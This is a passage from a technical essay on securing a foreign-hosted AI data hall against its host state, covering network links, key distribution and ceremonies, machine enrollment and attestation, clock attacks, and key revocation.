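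A state can also suspend permission after the terminal is installed. Starlink launched in Senegal in February 2026 under a five-year ministerial permit. That September the Supreme Court suspended the authorization after a petition from Sonatel, a rival telecom operator (Telecompaper, *Sonatel obtains court suspension of Starlink services in legal licensing appeal*). A facility operator that keeps a terminal without permission would be breaking the law, and the state can inspect the site and locate or jam the terminal's radio transmitter.

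A satellite link also exposes the operator to the satellite company's government. iTnews' *US has for years asked Musk to turn Starlink on or off* reported in October 2026 that Washington had made these requests for various countries. The same month, Ukraine complained that restrictions on its Starlink access were affecting military operations (Pham, *Ukraine reports Starlink restrictions affecting military operations*). An American operator is already subject to the US government, but a European operator that uses Starlink to protect itself against H gives the United States a way to have its link turned off.

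A second cable that leaves H through a different neighboring country is a more ordinary precaution, but it doesn't protect against H itself. Barrera and colleagues designed SCION, an alternative internet architecture in which senders choose among several paths, so that two endpoints can communicate as long as one path between them is free of attackers. If H is the attacker, no terrestrial path meets this condition, because every cable from the hall starts in H. Using two carriers doesn't help if H licenses both.

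A second cable protects against accidents and against interference by countries along the route. A neighbor that carries the only route home can cut the facility off, but it can't do so alone if there are two. The second route also lets another government watch part of the traffic, as Britain apparently did in 2013. If the operator encrypts everything under its own keys, that government sees only volumes and timing, which is usually an acceptable risk for a link that survives a cut.

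## Distributing keys outside the network

A private root, a pinned fingerprint and an encrypted tunnel all depend on someone having already established whose key is whose. If the hall learned this over H's network, H may have substituted its own keys. Encryption can't correct this, because a session with an impostor's key is encrypted just as well as one with the right key.

### Trusting the first key

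Engineers usually administer distant servers through Secure Shell (SSH). Each server has a host key, and the client needs to know the public half of that key before it connects, according to *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006). The client can keep its own list of servers and keys, or it can hold the key of one CA that certifies them all. The standard also allows the client to accept whatever key it receives on the first connection, save it, and check later connections against it.

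The shortcut was a deliberate compromise. No key infrastructure covered the internet's servers in 2006, and the standard's working group thought people wouldn't adopt a tool that was hard to use. An unchecked first connection protects against someone who only listens, but not against someone who can answer in the server's place, so Ylonen and Lonvick advise against allowing it by default.

An engineer in country A who connects to a new machine in H this way has no protection against interception, because H's carriers are already on the path. They can answer with their own key and open a second connection to the real machine. The engineer's computer saves the false key and gives a warning only when H stops intercepting, because the real key then fails to match the saved one. An engineer who assumes that a colleague has reinstalled the machine will probably delete the saved key, which is evidence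 of the interception.

Ylonen and Lonvick suggest checking the key's fingerprint by telephone or on paper. The telephone is a poor choice here because H's carriers also handle calls to the hall, and software can now imitate a colleague's voice. Paper that an employee brings from home avoids the carriers.

### A scheme for the example hall

A fingerprint isn't secret, so it is much easier to transport than a private key. Five employees can each take a copy to H on different flights. H gains nothing by reading the copies, and it would have to replace all five to get a false key accepted at the hall. The operator should send only public keys and fingerprints across the border wherever it can, and leave each private key in the device that made it.

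1. In country A, the operator generates its root key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. The room has no network connection. The root signs certificates for two subordinate CAs, one for the home servers and one for the hall's machines, and the HSM goes back into a safe.
2. Each machine bound for H generates its own key pair in a security chip, which releases only the public key.
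3. The operator certifies those public keys. Machines that pass through country A get their certificates before shipping. Two employees read the keys of the others on site after delivery.
4. The employees install the root's public key on the machines and compare its fingerprint with the paper copies. They also carry the fingerprints of the hall's keys home, where colleagues compare them with the keys that arrived over the network.
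5. The links then use mutual TLS under the private root, or a tunnel such as WireGuard, free software in which each end holds the other's public key in its configuration.

The comparison has to cover the whole fingerprint, which is 64 hexadecimal characters for SHA-256. If staff check only the first eight, an attacker needs about 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts to find a key that passes, which a state can easily do.

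The root key needs the most care, because anyone who can use it can create certificates that every machine in the hall accepts. The key that signs the DNS root, on which all DNSSEC depends, is a well-documented model. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers, none affiliated with ICANN, to activate an HSM that holds it. Trusted staff carry copies between sites in signed, sealed, tamper-evident bags. If they lose the chain of custody, the key counts as compromised and never enters service. The policy also publishes the PIN shared by every officer's smartcard, 11223344, so security depends on who holds the cards and who is watching.

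Rebuilding the key that encrypts the copies takes five of seven shares. The simplest such scheme uses a straight line whose height at zero is the secret. Each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single point is compatible with every possible secret. A threshold of five uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

Setting the threshold too high is dangerous as well. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul an election because decrypting the votes took all three trustees and one had lost his key, as Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reported. The association then moved to two of three. If each holder has an independent 5 percent chance of losing a share, the options compare as follows:

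| Shares needed | Holders who must collude to misuse the key | Chance of losing the key |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 0.4% |

One of Schneier's readers pointed out that three of five would have kept the association's original protection against two colluding trustees.

### What the scheme guarantees

The argument for the scheme has three premises:

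1. Each end holds the other's authentic public key, or an authentic root that certifies it.
2. Nobody else can use the matching private keys.
3. The protocol is sound, and so is the software that runs it.

If all three are true, H can use its control of routes, DNS and public CAs to delay, drop and observe traffic, but it can't read the traffic or alter it without being detected. These powers don't give H a private key, and the hall's software doesn't consult public CAs.

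H is weaker than the attacker assumed in the proofs behind this step. *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) lets the adversary carry every message between the parties. It can read, change, delay and replay messages, and start as many sessions as it likes. It can always get both parties to accept a connection by passing their messages along unchanged, so a protocol counts as secure if this is the only way. The adversary is then "a trusted wire, if not a broken one", meaning that it can either pass the messages along faithfully or stop the connection.

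Bellare and Rogaway proved that their protocols meet this definition, provided that certain keyed functions produce output that nobody without the key can tell from random. Stealing the key to one session doesn't expose the others. Their proof covers two parties who already share a secret, whereas the hall uses key pairs. In 2001 Canetti and Krawczyk proved more generally that any key exchange that satisfies their own definition can be combined with ordinary encryption and authentication to make a secure channel over links that an attacker controls. They applied this result to Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which modern TLS uses to agree on session keys.

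These results don't cover how the parties got their long-term keys. In the 1993 model, a generator hands out the keys and gives the adversary none. For the hall, couriers and engineers have to deliver the keys and keep them from the adversary, so most ways to attack the scheme concern the first two premises.

The third premise is fairly well supported. WireGuard doesn't quite fit the usual definition, because its first data packet also completes the opening exchange, but that only makes the proof harder and doesn't give an attacker a way in. Its ciphers are fixed, so H can't make the two ends use weaker ones. According to WireGuard's *Known Limitations*, an active attacker can redirect a gateway's packets to a different address, but they remain unreadable there. A firewall rule that ties the tunnel to one address prevents this. Software bugs are a greater risk than flaws in the mathematics,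 and a proof about the protocol doesn't rule them out.

### Enrolling thousands of machines

Enrolling servers by hand doesn't scale well. If two employees working together need five minutes per server, a hall of 10,000 takes them 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Replacements for failed machines also have to be enrolled.

Makers of network equipment have automated the process. *Secure Zero Touch Provisioning (SZTP)*, by Watsen, describes devices that arrive with a factory-installed identity certificate. An installer only has to put the device in place and connect the cables because, as an earlier draft by Watsen explained, sending trained specialists to every site would cost too much.

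The device also has to learn who owns it, a step that *Voucher Profile* (Watsen, 2018) calls imprinting. To prevent a device from accepting the first network it connects to, its manufacturer signs a voucher that assigns it to an owner. Watsen, Richardson and colleagues are still refining this approach in *A Voucher Artifact for Bootstrapping Protocols* (2026). Some vouchers contain a random number that limits them to a single use. For the others, the IETF's *Voucher Artifact* (2025) recommends short lifetimes with automatic renewal.

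Vouchers require the operator to trust the manufacturer. If H can pressure that company, it can get a voucher that names H as a machine's owner. H gains little by keeping the machine, because the key server at home won't release anything to an unenrolled machine. The greater danger is that H claims a machine, changes its software and then lets the operator enroll it.

Apple has published the most detailed account of enrollment for AI servers. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several teams check it again while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then certifies keys held in the server's hardware, and customers' devices send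 data only to servers with such a certificate.

Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers how Apple issued certificates to its Private Cloud Compute servers in the year to April 2026. An offline certificate authority (CA) signs the certificates in ceremonies that may cover thousands of servers. Software runs the same five checks on each server and confirms that the CA's hardware security modules have issued nothing between ceremonies. People from three separate teams must take part in each ceremony. The auditors found the controls effective, but some of the servers are in other companies' buildings around the world, and the audit didn't test those companies' physical security. For a facility abroad, the host state can influence physical security more easily than the other controls.

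### What attestation adds

Apple designs its own server chips, while most AI operators buy theirs. An operator that buys chips can use remote attestation to check machines that arrive from a supplier. At enrollment it works like this:

1. The home server sends the new machine a random number.
2. The machine's security chip generates a key pair. It signs a statement containing the random number, the fingerprint of the new public key and a measurement of the software it has loaded.
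3. The home server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, the measurement against a list of approved software, and the chip's identity against the operator's purchase records.
4. If everything matches, the public key goes to the next signing ceremony.

The random number shows that the statement is new. The fingerprint prevents H from relaying a genuine statement with its own key attached. H can still forward the whole exchange, but this enrolls the right machine for the operator. The purchase records matter because H can also buy genuine chips, which would pass the first two checks in step 3.

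Attestation reduces the need to trust on-site staff, because a laptop's key reported as a server's will fail the check. It doesn't detect an extra component soldered to the board in transit. It also depends on the chip maker's signing key, which H might steal or pressure the maker to misuse. When Apple extended its service to Google's data centers in June 2026, it addressed the signing-key risk by requiring attestation from two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware.

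### Couriers, customs and staff

H's customs officers can lawfully open a sealed bag, and under IANA's rule an operator would then have to treat any private key inside as compromised. Opening a bag that contains only fingerprints compromises no keys. Customs can also hold a pallet of servers for a week, which is long enough to alter them, so the machines need tamper switches and an inspection on arrival even if their keys never left their chips.

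The operator may still need to send the hall one secret, an optional WireGuard pre-shared key. Both ends mix this random value into the session keys to protect recorded traffic against future quantum computers. The operator can split the key into two random strings, each useless alone, and send them with different couriers. The hall then combines them bit by bit. IANA similarly divides temporary key shares among several people so that no courier can reassemble the key. If H copies both strings, the tunnel still has its ordinary public-key protection.

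H can also order the operator's staff to help and forbid them to tell anyone. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, for example, lets authorities demand a decryption key and ban disclosure of the demand. Staff who live in H should therefore have no power to issue certificates. H can also compel an employee visiting from country A, but that employee can report what happened after returning home. Requiring three approvers from different teams, as Apple does, protects against one dishonest employee, but a single order can cover all three if they live in H.

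A scheme that relies on travel needs to keep working when key holders can't travel. The operators of the DNS root planned to replace its key in 2021, but the outside key holders couldn't travel during the pandemic, according to a timeline from NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators. The root's operators generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSM model was reaching the end of its life. The replacement began signing on October 11, 2026. H could cause similar delays by refusing visas, so the facility's operator should install spare keys while its staff still have access.

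### Clocks

A machine needs the correct time to tell whether a certificate has expired. Most computers get the time over the Network Time Protocol (NTP), often without authentication, so H's carriers can supply a false time. If they set the hall's clocks back a year, its machines will accept certificates that expired during that year, including one whose private key H has since stolen. If they set the clocks forward, the machines will reject valid certificates.

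WireGuard's use of time creates a worse problem. The first message of each handshake contains a timestamp, and the receiver rejects any that isn't later than the last one it accepted, which prevents an attacker from replaying old messages. Suppose H sets the hall's clock to the latest date the format allows and records the next handshake. The home gateway will then reject everything the hall sends with a correct clock. If the gateway restarts and forgets the last timestamp, H can replay the recorded message. The hall's key is useless from then on, as the mailing-list post *another thread on montonic counter alternatives* explains. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-46873* (2023) rates the flaw as medium, 5.3 out of 10. It is more serious for a hall abroad, because replacing the key means enrolling the machine again.

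The mailing-list post discusses authenticated time, battery-powered clocks and a counter on disk, and notes that a counter needs storage that is always available and doesn't wear out. Authenticated time is circular if the machine needs the date to check the time server's certificate. A battery-powered clock is a better starting point. A typical quartz crystal drifts by about 20 parts per million, or roughly 10 minutes a year, which hardly matters for certificates that last several days. The operator can set the clocks before shipping and correct them only over the authenticated tunnel, by a few seconds at a time. Satellite time signals are an unsafe alternative because a transmitter near the hall could imitate them.

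### Renewal, revocation and recovery

The operator can easily revoke a hall machine's key because the servers that check it are at home. Once staff remove the machine from the key server's list, its next request fails. Revoking a home server's key is harder because the hall has to learn of the revocation, and H can block that message while presenting the stolen key.

Short-lived certificates for the home servers solve most of this. If they last three days, a stolen key works for three days at most, provided the hall's clocks are right. H cannot block renewal, because the home server renews its certificate inside country A and presents it when the hall connects. The hall's own certificates should last longer, since the hall has to renew them over a link that H can cut. After a long outage, the home servers could accept an expired hall certificate only for a renewal request, which staff would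 then check by hand.

If H copies the root's private key, the operator needs a new root. It can't use the old key to sign the announcement, because H could sign a false root the same way. DNS resolvers automatically accept a new root key if the current key has signed it and they have kept receiving it for 30 days. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95 percent of the resolvers that send data had adopted the new DNS root key. The waiting period works because everyone receives the same DNS root, so its operators would notice a false key. A hall in H receives only what H's carriers deliver, so H could send it a false key for 30 days without anyone at home finding out.

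As with a backup pin, the operator should instead install a second root before the machines ship and keep its private key in another safe under different officers. If the operator loses the first root, it can use the second to sign an order to stop trusting the first. H can delay that order but can't forge it. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes a similar reserve for the DNS root, where each new key is meant to spend about two years on standby so that it can enter service early if needed.

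Replacing a machine's key isn't enough if an attacker has been inside the machine, because malicious software there could use the new key too. Staff have to reinstall the machine from media brought from the home country and enroll it again, and attestation can then confirm which software it loaded.

### Where the network question ends

Even if every key is correct, H can still block the links. Ylonen and Lonvick call this a "wire cutter" attack and consider it almost impossible to avoid. To do more than block the links, H has to gain use of the private keys, which means getting access to the machines.

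H doesn't need to seize the whole hall for that. An inspector who spends an hour alone with an open server could attach a device to it, and Apple's threat model includes attackers who can defeat some of the hardware's protections this way. Security chips make copying a key slow and expensive, but H doesn't have to copy the key if it can make the captured machine sign with it. The key server would receive a valid signature from an enrolled machine and send that machine the key to the weights.

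The operator can configure the key server to stop releasing keys when a machine's tamper switch trips or the data hall stops responding. This protects weights that are still encrypted. Machines that are already running hold the weights in memory, where the host state can try to read them, and changing the route, certificate or courier used to deliver the keys does not protect those weights.
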